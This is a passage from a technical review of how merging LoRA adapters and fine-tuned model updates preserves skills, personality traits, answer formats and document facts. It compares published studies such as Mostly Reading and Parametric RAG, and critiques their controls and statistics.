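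The average of all 958 public adapters still scored 0.028 above the base model, although no adapter had a merge weight above about 0.1%. This gain most likely comes from changes that many adapters share. Su, Mo and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result in *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference* with 256 adapters, each trained on a different task. Averaging them uniformly raised the mean score on ten benchmarks outside the training tasks from 59.5 to 61.9 for Mistral-7B and from 66.6 to 67.2 for Phi-3.

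Most of the improvement on Mistral came from question answering. On ARC-easy, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 68.9 to 78.7. A single adapter trained on all the tasks together scored 84.8. Averaging shrinks a change unique to one adapter to 0.4% of its size, so the merged model is unlikely to have gained nearly ten points by storing science facts from individual adapters. It more likely picked up a general habit of answering questions, which many of the tasks would teach. That would also explain why Phi-3, which was already instruction-trained, gained less.

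### Personality traits

Personality is a useful test because a developer can train opposite traits on the same kind of conversation. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) used the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 dialogues showing a high level of the trait and another on 10,000 showing a low level. Subtracting the base weights from each copy gave ten updates. They did the same with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

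To measure traits, they asked the model the 44 items of a standard personality questionnaire as interview questions. GPT-4o rated the answers for each trait from 1 to 5, and its ratings correlated at 0.92 with human ratings on a sample of 400 responses. As a second measure, they had each model introduce itself in 300 words and counted types of words associated with each trait.

Merging one personality update at a time worked very well. Sun and colleagues varied the merge weight from 0.1 to 2.0 and found a correlation above 0.9 between the weight and the questionnaire score. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 with the low update to 4.9 with the high update. Merge weights above 1 exaggerated a trait beyond its level in the fine-tuned model.

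Sun and colleagues then added five updates at once, each for a different trait, in all 32 combinations of high and low. The merge weights ran from 0.1 to 0.4, because the models became worse at following instructions when the five weights added up to more than 2. This limit fits the prediction that the part shared by the updates grows with the merge weight times the number of updates, although Sun and colleagues did not isolate that part.

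The traits remained separately visible, but less clearly. These are the mean correlations between the intended level of a trait and the level measured in the five-trait merges:

| Method | Questionnaire, Llama | Questionnaire, Qwen | Word counts, Llama | Word counts, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Task arithmetic with DARE | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
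| TIES | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Prompting, no merge | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the drop from above 0.9 to interference, and note that every pair of the ten updates had a cosine above 0.3. Thinning the updates with DARE improved the questionnaire results, which is consistent with their explanation. However, they tested single traits at merge weights up to 2.0 and combined traits only up to 0.4. A narrower range usually lowers a correlation even if the model responds just as strongly to each unit of merge weight, because random variation then accounts for more of the differences in scores. Some of the apparent interference may therefore be an effect of testing lower weights.

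The correlations show that raising one trait's merge weight tends to raise its score while the other traits vary, but they don't measure how much of the trait survives. The share of the trait recovered at a stated merge weight would be more informative for a comparison with facts.

Subtracting the updates shows how much they have in common. Removing an update for high openness from the base model lowered its openness score from 4.24 to 2.28, as intended. In the scores Sun and colleagues list, removing a low-trait update also lowered the score for each of the five traits, with openness falling to 3.44, although they write that it raised the scores. The models had begun to answer with disclaimers about being an AI without feelings.

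The likely explanation is that all ten updates make the model more likely to talk like a person, and subtracting one removes that tendency along with the trait. Removing the high version of a trait always lowered the score more than removing the low version, so the updates also contain something specific to each trait. A merge could preserve the shared tendency almost perfectly and still lose the individual personalities.

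A trait can also survive a merge with a model fine-tuned for something else. Sun and colleagues combined an extraversion update with one that had taught the model to play historical and fictional characters. The merge raised the model's extraversion score when playing Beethoven from 2.4 to 3.9. The researchers gave the trait update a merge weight of 1.4 and the character update 0.6, so this merge strengthened the trait rather than diluting it.

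Personality traits also differ from unknown facts because the base model may already be able to represent them. When Sun and colleagues prompted the base model to adopt a personality, its internal activity closely resembled that of the fine-tuned model, with cosine similarities above 0.90. They conclude that the updates mostly amplify these existing traits. However, a prompt cannot make a model recall a birthplace it has never encountered unless the prompt states it.

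### Formats that conflict

Answer formats usually help merging because the specialists share them, but not when two models have learned incompatible formats. A reasoning model writes its working between an opening and a closing marker before giving its answer, whereas an ordinary instruction-trained model gives only the answer. In *RAIN-Merging*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) merged one model of each kind to try to make a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model follow instructions better.

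Updates that look compatible because they are nearly perpendicular can still affect the same behaviour, as in the example with three weights. The main directions of the two updates had cosines below 0.1 in every layer, but after a merge by task arithmetic, 6.4% of the outputs on an instruction-following test lacked the closing marker. Without the marker, the working and the answer run together, which can break an instruction such as a word limit.

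Huang and colleagues repaired the format by changing the instruction update before adding it. They ran the reasoning model on 150 examples and recorded the inputs that reached each weight matrix at the thinking markers. They then removed the part of the instruction update that responds to those inputs, so the update no longer directly changes the matrix's output at those markers. Next, they used 365 examples to give more weight to the parts of the update that direct attention to the instructions. After both steps, every output had the closing marker.

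The repair preserved the reasoning model's abilities, but much of the instruction model's advantage was still missing:

| Model | Instruction following | Reasoning and general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Instruction-trained model | 52.9 | 43.3 |
| Task arithmetic | 46.0 | 49.6 |
| Repaired merge | 48.1 | 55.6 |

Starting from the reasoning model, task arithmetic recovered 21% of the instruction model's advantage and the repaired merge recovered 45%. Measured as retention, these results are 87% and 91%, but the reasoning model scores 83% before any merging. At this size, the two models had slightly different ancestors because the reasoning model came from a mathematical version of the base. This difference probably doesn't fully explain the loss, since the repaired merge recovered a similar 44% with a Llama pair. It recovered 84% with a 14-billion-parameter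 pair, although the gap between those two models was smaller.

A format can also affect how a merge looks under test. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, trained adapters for six tasks on a small Qwen model and measured how far merged adapters depart from simple addition. If two updates A and B act independently, the logits of the merged model should satisfy:

merged logits = (logits with A) + (logits with B) − (base logits)

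Zhu measured how much the merged model's next-word probabilities differed from those this equation predicts. Dividing that difference by the average effect of the separate updates gives an interference ratio. For a merge of a coding adapter and a safety adapter, the ratio on coding prompts fell about twentyfold when a standard instruction template surrounded each prompt.

The template lowered the ratio by making the effects of the separate adapters about 13 times larger, not by reducing the interference. Two other instruction templates had a similar effect, while a meaningless prefix of the same length did not. The protection failed with more adapters, as the ratio under the same template rose from 0.003 for two merged adapters to 0.82 for six. A low ratio for two adapters tested in their training format is therefore weak evidence about merges of many adapters or about prompts in other formats.

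The skill scores in merging studies may still be correct, because Zhu found that the ratio poorly predicted whether a merged model behaved like its specialists. In merges whose performance had collapsed, removing the non-additive part of the internal activity repaired almost none of the damage. The collapse came from the updates' separate effects, which can conflict even if they add up exactly, as when two updates push the same answer in opposite directions.

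### When the wrong skill works as well as the right one

A merged model may perform a task well without preserving anything specific to the adapter for that task. Li and Chen (2026) tested this possibility in *SKILL2STEER*. A separate network reads a skill document, such as advice on how to search for information and when to stop, and produces two thin matrices for each layer of Qwen3-8B. The matrices are like LoRA's, but their product acts on the layer's output instead of changing its weights.

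The task was to answer questions using a search engine. On 1,500 questions that needed a single fact, the unmodified model scored 38.5 and the model with the correct skill scored 46.6. A skill document from an unrelated field gave 47.9. The average of nine skills gave 47.1, and it also matched the separately chosen skills on questions that needed several facts (30.2 against 30.0).

On a subset of 600 questions, random changes of the same size scored 37.3 and 40.2, no better than the unmodified model's 40.5. The trained changes had a similar effect on how the model acted. Without them, it wrote an average of 2,238 characters per step and answered before searching on 30.5% of questions. With the correct skill, it wrote 45 characters per step and searched first on 99.9%.

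The behaviour appeared only once the change passed a sharp threshold of strength. At a quarter and a half of full strength, the model kept writing at length and scored no better than without the change. At one and a half times full strength, its score fell to 22.2. Averaging nine unrelated changes would leave each far below the threshold, so a behaviour contained in only one of them would be lost. Since the average worked as well as a single skill, the nine changes must have been nearly the same in the parts that produced the behaviour.

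Li and Chen found the same pattern with ordinary LoRA adapters. An average of the adapters matched the separate ones on single-fact questions, and an adapter made from the wrong skill document did as well as one made from the right document. They tested one kind of task on one base model, and they caution that the document may matter more for skills that differ in factual content.

Liu and colleagues merged the public adapters they had collected by plain averaging and by adaptive merging, which fits the merge weights to 100 labelled examples of the task. An adaptive merge that included the task's own adapter scored 0.675, a little above the 0.657 of that adapter alone. When they replaced the public adapters' values with random numbers, the merge still scored 0.672, which suggests that little of the gain came from useful skills in those adapters. They suggest that fitting the merge weights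 mainly protects against overfitting to the 100 examples.

The content of the adapters did matter in some of Liu and colleagues' tests. When the task's own adapter was absent, choosing public adapters by their performance on the task worked better than choosing at random. Adapters that the team had trained on closely related tasks also helped, even alongside the task's own adapter. This benefit shrank as they excluded more of the most relevant adapters, until the merge did no better than with random numbers. Skills can therefore transfer between adapters, but a good score after merging does not show that they did.

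### The fairest standard for facts

The averaged search skills and the library of 256 adapters almost certainly succeeded because of behaviour that the merged updates share. *MergeBench* is harder to interpret. Its specialists cover different subjects, but most of them learned from requests paired with suitable replies. On a pretrained base model, all five updates may therefore contain the same basic habit of responding to a request, which could raise scores in several subjects. An instruction-trained base model already has that habit, so the specialists have less to add. Neither case shows that a skill unique to one specialist survives at the 83% to 90% rate that the averages suggest.

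The closer comparisons for a fact stored in only one adapter are the task adapter averaged with 29 others, the five combined personality traits and the thinking markers. Merging considerably weakened the task adapter and the personality traits, and it made the thinking markers fail in a minority of outputs. Skill merging is therefore fairly reliable for a few specialists built on a strong base model, especially with tuned merge weights, but it does not generally protect behaviour that only one update contains. The average task adapter kept about a fifth of its gain when averaged with 29 others, so a document adapter that kept a fifth of its gain in factual recall under the same conditions would have done equally well.

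## Document content and reading behaviour measured in the same merged adapters

In the skill merges, behaviour that many updates shared survived best. Merges differ so much in size and merge weight that a fair comparison of skills and facts has to score both in the same merged model. *Mostly Reading*, the October 2026 study by Pulici and colleagues, comes closest to this. They tested the same adapters with and without the source document in the prompt, and the two tests lead to opposite conclusions about whether merging preserves a document.

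### One adapter per article

The study used 150 English Wikipedia articles, 25 from each of six fields, including law and biology. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote twelve questions and answers about each article. The researchers used eight for training and kept three factual questions and one true-or-false item for testing. They trained one rank-8 LoRA adapter per article on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training example contained an instruction, the article, a question and its answer. Training covered all of this text, so most of the training signal came from the article.

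The cloze probe tests each held-out fact without the article, using a sentence with a gap, such as "The boiling point of water at sea level is ___". The score is the share of the correct answer's words that the model supplies.

To check what the probe responds to, Pulici and colleagues kept each article's eight training questions and changed the accompanying text. The table gives cloze recall relative to the base model, with 95% confidence intervals.

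| Text in the training examples | Change in cloze recall | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| The article | +0.094 | +0.056 to +0.134 |
| The article rewritten in neutral prose | +0.097 | +0.054 to +0.141 |
| A template listing six facts from the article | +0.034 | −0.014 to +0.083 |
| No text | −0.132 | −0.176 to −0.087 |
| A different article, tested on the questions' article | −0.028 | −0.058 to +0.003 |
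| A different article, tested on that different article | +0.056 | +0.017 to +0.097 |

The last two rows are the most informative because the text an adapter read and the questions it practised came from different articles. Recall improved for the article that supplied the text but not for the one that supplied the questions. Clear gains appeared only when an adapter had trained on the full content of the article being tested, so the probe seems to measure stored content.

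### An adapter trained on the wrong document

An adapter trained on a different article has had the same practice at answering questions but has never seen the facts being tested. If it does as well as the specialist, the test is not measuring knowledge of those facts. Pulici and colleagues first made this comparison open-book, with 120 pairs of articles from the same field. The specialists improved on the base model by 0.309, and adapters for the other article in each pair improved on it by 0.273. That is 88% of the specialists' improvement, with an interval of 77% to 101%, so the data are compatible with the specialists having no advantage.

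The same control, run beside the merges, averaged the scores of five random adapters from outside each collection of articles, because single draws varied widely. In collections of 16 or more articles, these adapters recovered 82% of the specialists' open-book advantage over the base model (77% to 87%), but 2% of their advantage on the cloze probe (−19% to 17%). Most of the open-book gain from a document's own adapter is therefore available from an adapter for almost any other document.

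Using a related document's adapter did not detectably help with an article's facts. For each of 30 articles, the researchers searched 120 other adapters for the one whose update was closest to that of the article's own adapter. The chosen adapters scored 0.435 on the cloze probe, against 0.415 for random adapters and 0.507 for the articles' own. With only 30 articles, the interval includes an advantage of up to 0.075 over random adapters, so this is weak evidence that similar adapters hold nothing useful.

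The improvement the adapters share on the open-book test may not come entirely from better reading behaviour. Some of it may come from getting used to the adapters' training format, because the base model took the test in that format instead of its usual chat format. Some may also come from giving shorter answers. In *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) point out that the word-overlap score used here favours short answers, and give an example in which a correct but detailed answer scored 0.33 and a concise one scored 1.0. Pulici and colleagues checked that answer length did not distort their comparison of merged adapters with specialists, but that check did not cover the base model.

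### What the merges kept

The researchers assembled 56 collections of 2 to 32 articles, some from a single field and some from all six. For each collection, they made one merged adapter with each of three methods: averaging the LoRA factors at the correct scale, averaging the finished updates and compressing the result to rank 8, and applying TIES to the factors. They also trained one rank-8 adapter jointly on each collection's training examples.

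These are the recovered shares for collections of 16 or more articles:

| Adapter used for the whole collection | Open-book | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Random adapter from outside | 82% (77% to 87%) | 2% (−19% to 17%) |
| The three merges | 87% to 89% | 12% to 16% |
| Joint training | 99% (93% to 106%) | 94% (70% to 139%) |

The merges may have kept none of the specialists' gain in cloze recall or up to about a third of it, since the intervals for the share kept all start below zero and none extends above 32%. The merges retained 80% to 87% of the specialists' total cloze recall, which looks far better, but the base model alone reached 81%.

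The joint adapters rule out the possibility that any adapter covering many documents does badly on gapped sentences, even if it contains the facts. A joint adapter has the same rank as a merged one, covers the same articles and was tested on the same sentences, yet it recovered nearly all of the specialists' advantage. The interval for this recovery is wide because the specialists' advantage, the denominator, is small, but its lower end of 70% is still more than double the highest upper bound for any merge.

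The joint adapters did this with much less training per document. Each one trained for 500 steps, the same as a single specialist, so when it covered 16 articles, each article received a sixteenth of the training. Training the joint adapters for 16 times as many steps changed their open-book retention by less than 0.02.

Smaller collections give a different picture. This table shows cloze retention for collections drawn from all six fields:

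| Articles | Random adapter | Averaged factors | Averaged updates | TIES | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.876 | 1.005 | 1.056 | 1.065 | 1.066 |
| 4 | 0.901 | 1.044 | 0.987 | 1.044 | 1.139 |
| 8 | 0.873 | 0.919 | 0.847 | 0.853 | 1.085 |
| 16 | 0.811 | 0.849 | 0.853 | 0.842 | 0.966 |
| 25 | 0.818 | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.827 | 0.993 |
| 32 | 0.817 | 0.796 | 0.831 | 0.819 | 1.000 |

With two or four articles, the merges recalled about as much as the specialists, but with eight, two of the three merges recalled less than the random adapter. This is roughly what dilution would produce if an update can still teach a fact at a half or a quarter of its size but not at an eighth. The results are too noisy to show how many articles it takes for recall to fail, since the first row covers five pairs of articles with three factual questions each. The decline was less clear in collections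 from a single field. There, joint training on two articles did worse than a random adapter, and the researchers could not explain why.

Across all 56 collections, average retention per document was 0.043 to 0.052 higher for the merges than for the random adapter, with intervals that exclude zero. For joint training, it was 0.150 higher. Merging therefore preserves some document content, though the evidence is much weaker in the larger collections.

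Averaging may not account for the whole loss, because all three merges also compress the result into a rank-8 adapter, which can't fully hold the sum of 32 updates. Compression kept 72% of the averaged updates' squared size at four articles and only 38% at 32. This lowered open-book retention by at most 0.034, which is unsurprising if the reading behaviour lies in a few shared directions. Facts that each lie in a different direction could lose more, but Pulici and colleagues report no cloze score for the uncompressed average. They also searched for a better merge weight than 1/N using only open-book scores, and found no consistent improvement. A larger weight might still have recovered some facts.

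### The false curve and three other errors

The scale error described earlier nearly led Pulici and colleagues to publish a different account of merging. With 32 articles, the error shrank each update to 1/1024 of its trained size instead of 1/32. As a result, open-book retention falsely appeared to fall from 0.82 with four articles to 0.62 with 32, in collections from all six fields.

The base model's score is about 0.61 of the specialists', so the curve mostly shows merged models reverting to the base model. The random adapter, a single adapter for an unrelated article, kept between 0.88 and 0.97 of the specialists' score. Averaging adapters that all share a behaviour should preserve at least as much of it as one of them has, so the merged models' drop below the random adapter indicates a problem.

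Correcting the scale raised open-book retention by 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the collection. Retention then stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, with no steady decline. The low cloze shares come from merges at the correct scale, so the scaling error cannot explain them. Someone looking only at open-book scores would have concluded before the correction that merging destroys document adapters, and afterwards that it barely harms them.

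Three other errors also produced plausible results:

- A default setting in the training software cut long examples at 1,024 tokens (word fragments). In 44% of the articles, this removed every word of every answer. Adapters trained without the article then appeared to beat those trained with it by 0.168 open-book. After the correction, they trailed by 0.049.
- A leftover setting that discouraged repeated words lowered some of the specialists' scores, which made one set of merges seem slightly better than the specialists.
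- The first cloze tests ran the adapters on a higher-precision version of the base model than the one used in training. Testing at the training precision reduced the specialists' cloze gain by 0.045, or nearly a third.

The precision error matters most here, because the cloze shares are calculated by dividing by that gain.

### How far the cloze result can be trusted

In the collections of 16 or more articles, the specialists' cloze recall was 0.105 above the base model's. If every answer were either right or wrong, this would be a net gain of about one fact in ten, and the merges would have kept one or two facts in a hundred. The finding therefore concerns a small set of facts, but the contrast between merging and joint training is still fairly secure. Joint training scored higher than each merge by 0.17 to 0.18 of the specialists' cloze recall, and no interval for that difference went below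 0.114.

The gain may be small because of how the adapters were trained. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training document adapters on stories and patient records, using the same Llama model and a smaller Qwen model. The models were then asked questions without seeing the document, and their answers were scored by overlap with the correct ones. Adapters trained only on questions and answers scored about 0.19 to 0.26. Adapters that also had the source text in their training prompts scored 0.11 to 0.13, and those trained on the raw text alone scored close to the base model. Zuo and colleagues reason that a model with the text in its prompt can answer by reading, so training does little to make the adapter store the answer.

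Pulici and colleagues' adapters trained without any text did badly on the cloze probe, which is consistent with that explanation because their eight questions did not cover the facts under test. Zuo and colleagues, by contrast, generated questions from passages throughout each document. Better training might store facts more strongly, and a stronger update can be diluted further before the answer changes. The 12% to 16% recovered here should not be treated as a general rate for facts.

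Very long training could have the opposite effect. The specialists trained on each example about a thousand times, and Horoi and colleagues found that long fine-tuning makes models merge worse, especially with LoRA. In their tests on image classification, merges of LoRA adapters were most accurate after 128 training steps or fewer. By 2,048 steps, accuracy had fallen by 5 to 6 points with plain averaging and by more than 16 with TIES, although the separate adapters had improved slightly. More than half of the training examples that the merged models forgot were among the hardest 30%, which a model tends to memorise individually. A fact about one article resembles such an example because it can't be derived from a general rule. Stopping earlier might preserve more facts, provided that the adapters had learned them by then.

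The base model had also probably seen these Wikipedia articles in pretraining. Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier document-adapter studies for this in *Where Should a Document Live*, because such tests may measure recall of old knowledge instead of storage of new knowledge. The adapters in *Mostly Reading* may have made half-known facts easier to retrieve. If training strengthens both equally, facts the base model nearly knows should be easier to preserve than new ones, by the earlier logit argument, so the merges' poor cloze scores give no reason to expect new facts to do better. The merged adapters in *Where Should a Document Live* also deteriorated on documents the base model did not know.

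Some direct evidence indicates that the random-adapter control works for unknown facts. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, trained an adapter for each of 150 films on a small Qwen model that could answer only about 1% of the test questions. In a test on 30 of the films, each film's own adapter raised the rate of exactly correct answers by 0.283 (0.183 to 0.400), while an adapter for a different film did not change it. This supports the view that such knowledge is specific to one adapter, but the experiment includes no result for merged adapters.

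All the scores in *Mostly Reading* come from one base model, one adapter rank and one training schedule. A larger model or a higher rank could raise or lower the shares.

### Shared behaviour and unique facts

Pulici and colleagues compared facts with a reading behaviour, but the two also differed in how many of the merged adapters held them. All 150 adapters trained in the same format on the same kind of task, so all of them learned the reading behaviour, while each article's facts were mostly in one adapter. Averaging would produce the same split even if facts and skills were equally robust, so the results, even if accurate, do not show that facts are more fragile. The researchers partly acknowledge this, noting that adapters trained in different formats might share less behaviour.

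An older study, *Fuse to Forget* (Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava, 2023), separates the two explanations better. It fine-tuned GPT-2 three times, each time on 3,000 news articles, of which 1,000 were the same in all three runs. Its measure of memorisation is a ratio that is 1.00 for the original model and falls as a model memorises an article. Each fine-tuned model scored 0.22 on its own training articles. The average of the three models scored about 0.66 on articles that only one had seen, but 0.24 on those all three had seen, so it kept almost all the memorisation they shared.

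Zaman and colleagues also ran the reverse test, with rules instead of texts. They trained six copies of BERT, an older language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive, and taught each copy a different artificial shortcut, such as deciding by which of two marker words came last. The average of all six models judged reviews slightly better than the separate copies, but its accuracy on the shortcuts fell to about chance. In another test, two models shared one shortcut and each had one of its own. Averaging them kept the shared shortcut with a small loss and mostly erased the other two. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) reports the same pattern for visual cues in image models.

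In these experiments, merging preserved shared texts but not unshared rules, so retention depended more on how many models held something than on whether it was a text or a rule. This favours the shared-versus-unique explanation of Pulici and colleagues' result, but doesn't prove it. GPT-2 and BERT are small, the researchers averaged whole models instead of LoRA adapters, and assigning a higher probability to a memorised article is easier than recalling a fact from it on request. Applying the same test to the document adapters would require a fact that all of them had learned and an answering habit that only one had.

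## Merging adapters that each store different documents

When each document has its own adapter, each fact is usually stored in only one of them. Merging preserved such unshared content worst in the experiments with news articles and artificial shortcuts. *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Su, Tang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless builds a question-answering system that merges document adapters. Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and puts their text in the prompt. Parametric retrieval instead trains one adapter per document in advance. For each question, the system searches for a few relevant documents and merges their adapters, and the model answers without the documents' text in the prompt. The shorter prompt makes answering faster.

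Su, Tang and colleagues reported that their system was faster and more accurate than using retrieved text. Tang and colleagues later found that adapters did not consistently beat text, and that combining the two worked best. Both studies used Wikipedia paragraphs, so Rakotonirina and colleagues' objection about documents already seen in pretraining applies to them.

### Documents the base model did not know

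In September 2026, Rakotonirina and colleagues at Amazon published a comparison that used less familiar documents. They merged Qwen3-8B adapters for four collections: IBM support notes (TechQA), company earnings reports (FinQA), fictional patient records (LongHealth), and long stories and articles (QuALITY). A larger model wrote questions about each document, and Qwen3-8B answered them with the document in its prompt. A rank-64 adapter then learned to reproduce those answers, including the probability of each word, without the document.

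This training stored the documents well. With the right document's adapter, the TechQA score rose from 21.1 to 74.3, almost the same as with the document in the prompt (74.7). The FinQA score rose from 2.9 to 49.0, compared with 66.8 with the document in the prompt.

For the merging test, a search returned the chunks of text most relevant to each question, in chunks of about 1,000 tokens. The researchers then averaged the adapters of the documents those chunks came from, counting each document once. Here, the recovered share compares the merged adapter with the adapter selected using a single chunk.

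| Test | No document | One chunk's adapter | Average number of adapters merged | Merged score | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechQA | 21.1 | 57.4 | 3.0 | 23.5 | 7% |
| TechQA | 21.1 | 57.4 | 4.9 | 21.7 | 2% |
| FinQA | 2.9 | 34.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 6% |
| FinQA | 2.9 | 34.5 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 7% |
| QuALITY | 43.6 | 70.8 | 2.2 | 56.0 | 46% |
| QuALITY | 43.6 | 70.8 | 4.8 | 44.2 | 2% |

The adapter for a single retrieved chunk scored below the right document's adapter because the search sometimes picked the wrong document. Search errors cannot explain why scores fell as more adapters were merged, since retrieving more chunks makes it more likely that the right adapter is among them.

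QuALITY seems to hold up better at first because several chunks often came from the same story. With three chunks, questions averaged 1.4 documents each, so at least 60% of them involved only one adapter and no merging. Once the average approached five adapters, QuALITY had lost almost everything too.

These results weaken the explanation that factual recall was poor in *Mostly Reading* because its adapters had stored little. The TechQA adapters added 53 points, and merging three of them still removed nearly all of the gain. However, the scores do not measure how wide a margin the right answers had over wrong ones before merging.

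FinQA is an especially strict test. The model has to write a formula whose result is within 1% of the correct value, so one wrong figure can make an otherwise correct answer fail. TechQA is less strict, because another language model judges whether the answer agrees with the reference in substance. Scores on TechQA collapsed just as quickly, so strict marking is not the main cause.

Larger adapters did not help. With the adapters for ten retrieved chunks merged, the model scored about 5 on FinQA and between 40 and 49 on LongHealth, whether the adapters were small or large. With no document, it scores 37.5 on LongHealth.

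Rakotonirina and colleagues also tested two ways of storing documents outside the weights, both of which compress the internal record that a model keeps of text it has read. They combined documents by joining these records end to end, which avoids dilution because nothing is averaged. When the records were compressed separately, the TechQA score still fell from 65.4 with one chunk to 26.4 with ten. When the records were trained to work in combination, the score stayed at about 71. Storing documents in isolation can therefore lower scores even without dilution, and averaging adds dilution as a second problem.

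### Joint training and the capacity of one adapter

Joint training scored higher than merging but far lower than the right document's own adapter. A single adapter trained on all the documents in a collection scored 40.0 on TechQA and 13.0 on FinQA, against 23.5 and 4.9 for the three-chunk merges and 74.3 and 49.0 for that document's adapter. Merging did worse than these scores suggest, because the joint adapters had to cover 496 and 380 documents while each merge covered about three. In *Mostly Reading*, where joint adapters covered at most 32 short articles, they recovered nearly all of the specialists' factual recall.

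An adapter of fixed size can store only a limited amount of information. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, a 2026 conference paper, measured this limit with PhoneBook, a list of invented names and phone numbers. PhoneBook is an unusually clean test of injected facts because the base model cannot know or infer the numbers and only an exact match counts. The study trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on lists of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. At each rank, recall stayed high up to a certain list length and then dropped sharply. Higher-rank adapters could store longer lists. A second test, which taught the model false facts such as Paris being in Italy, showed the same pattern.

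An adapter's capacity grew more slowly than its size. Adapters stored the most per trained parameter at low ranks, around 4, which suggests splitting a large collection among many small adapters. The researchers tested this with a 64,000-token phone list. Eight rank-4 adapters, each holding an eighth of the list, recalled far more than one rank-32 adapter of the same total size. However, the researchers never merged the adapters, because for every question they activated the one that held the answer. Merging becomes attractive when nobody knows in advance which adapter holds the answer.

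Another reason to merge is to avoid retraining whenever new documents arrive. *MEMO* (Quek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) stores a collection of documents in a whole language model instead of an adapter. This 14-billion-parameter "memory model" is fine-tuned on questions and answers generated from the documents. A second language model then answers the user's question by sending simpler questions to the memory model.

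To test merging, they split ten books and film scripts from NarrativeQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, into two halves. They trained a separate memory model on each half, using about 640,000 question-answer pairs per half, then merged the two models. The table compares the best merge with a single memory model trained on both halves.

| Model that questions the memory | No memory model | Best merge | Joint training | Share of joint training's gain |
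|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.4 | 15.8 | 26.9 | 49% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 26.6 | 34.5 | 53.6 | 29% |

Merging two memory models lost between half and three quarters of what joint training achieved. Quek and colleagues do not report scores for the two models before merging, so their results do not show how much each one lost. The merged scores may also be slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best of 14 merges using the same questions they used for the reported scores.

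The share could be smaller with Gemini-3-Flash because the facts that survive merging overlap with those Gemini can already supply. Gemini answered over a quarter of the questions without any memory model, and facts from well-known books may be both the easiest to preserve in a merge and the ones Gemini is most likely to supply unaided. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Merging saved computing time. Once the second half of the collection had arrived, total training time was 48 hours on eight processors, compared with 72 hours for retraining on everything. With Gemini-3-Flash, the merged memory model still beat every retrieval system tested. With Qwen2.5-32B, it scored 15.8, well below two of those systems, which scored 20.6 and 21.4, although Quek and colleagues write that it beats them all.

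### Merge methods and scale

Rakotonirina and colleagues compared plain averaging, TIES, DARE and concatenation of the adapters' factors. With five retrieved chunks, the four methods scored within about a point of one another on every test, ranging from 21.7 to 22.5 on TechQA. If plain averaging loses facts by diluting them, a method such as TIES might have been expected to save some and score higher.

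They conclude that the problem is combining independently trained adapters at all, whatever the method. The TechQA and FinQA results only weakly support this, because every method had already fallen almost to the no-document score. LongHealth and QuALITY left more room for differences, with merged scores 13 and 12 points above the no-document score, and the methods scored about the same there too. But some of those questions drew all their chunks from one document, which meant a single adapter, so the choice of merge method could not matter. They also report no search over merge weights, so a weight above 1/N might have done better.

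*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* found clearer differences between merging methods on PaperQA, a test with 450 questions about the introductions of 15 recent machine-learning papers. GPT-4.1 marks each answer from 0 to 10. Each adapter stored one paper. For every question, a text search picked the three most relevant papers, and the system merged their adapters. TIES did best, with averaging close behind. DARE did worse, perhaps because dropping entries at random discards precise information.

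Concatenating the factors without rescaling made the score collapse, because it adds the three updates at full size instead of averaging them. When the researchers rescaled the factors to give the exact average, the score recovered to about the level of their ordinary averaging method. According to the paper, Su, Tang and colleagues' system uses unscaled concatenation. Adding a few updates at full size may work if each one is small, so differences in scale could explain some of the disagreement about parametric retrieval.

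The ordinary averaging method in this study had the scale error that misled Pulici and colleagues, but correcting it made little difference to the PaperQA scores. This may be because the error is only threefold with three adapters, compared with 32-fold with 32. Both versions may also have kept few of the papers' specific facts and earned marks for answers the model could work out or partly guess.

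The merges of whole memory models varied more. Quek and colleagues obtained these scores with Qwen2.5-32B asking the questions:

| Merge method | Score |
|---|---|
| TIES, keeping 30% of each update | 15.8 |
| TIES, keeping 50% | 12.2 |
| DARE with plain merging, keeping 30% | 15.5 |
| DARE with plain merging, keeping 50% | 9.8 |
| DARE with plain merging, keeping 70% | 13.7 |
| Both updates added at a merge weight of 1 | 12.7 |
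| Joint training | 26.9 |

They recommend keeping a small part of each update, but the evidence is weak. The DARE scores fall and then rise again as the share kept increases, and repeated runs of one setting varied by up to about two and a half points.

Adding both updates at full size dilutes neither, yet the merged model scored less than half as high as the jointly trained model. Dilution therefore can't be the only cause of the loss. Either the two updates must have interfered with each other, or their shared part, which the addition doubled, must have disturbed the model.

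### Merging before the adapter exists

Documents can also be merged before they are converted into adapters. Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, which use a shared network to turn a document into an adapter, first produce an intermediate representation called a latent and then convert it into weights. Latent Merger, a method from Yang and colleagues, averages the latents of several documents, adds a learned correction and converts the result into a single adapter of the usual size.

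A small extra network makes the correction. The researchers trained it on groups of two to five SQuAD passages to imitate the answers that each passage's own adapter would give, while keeping the language model and the adapter generator fixed. Latent Merger is therefore not merging in the strict sense, because it requires some training, but only once and not for each new set of documents.

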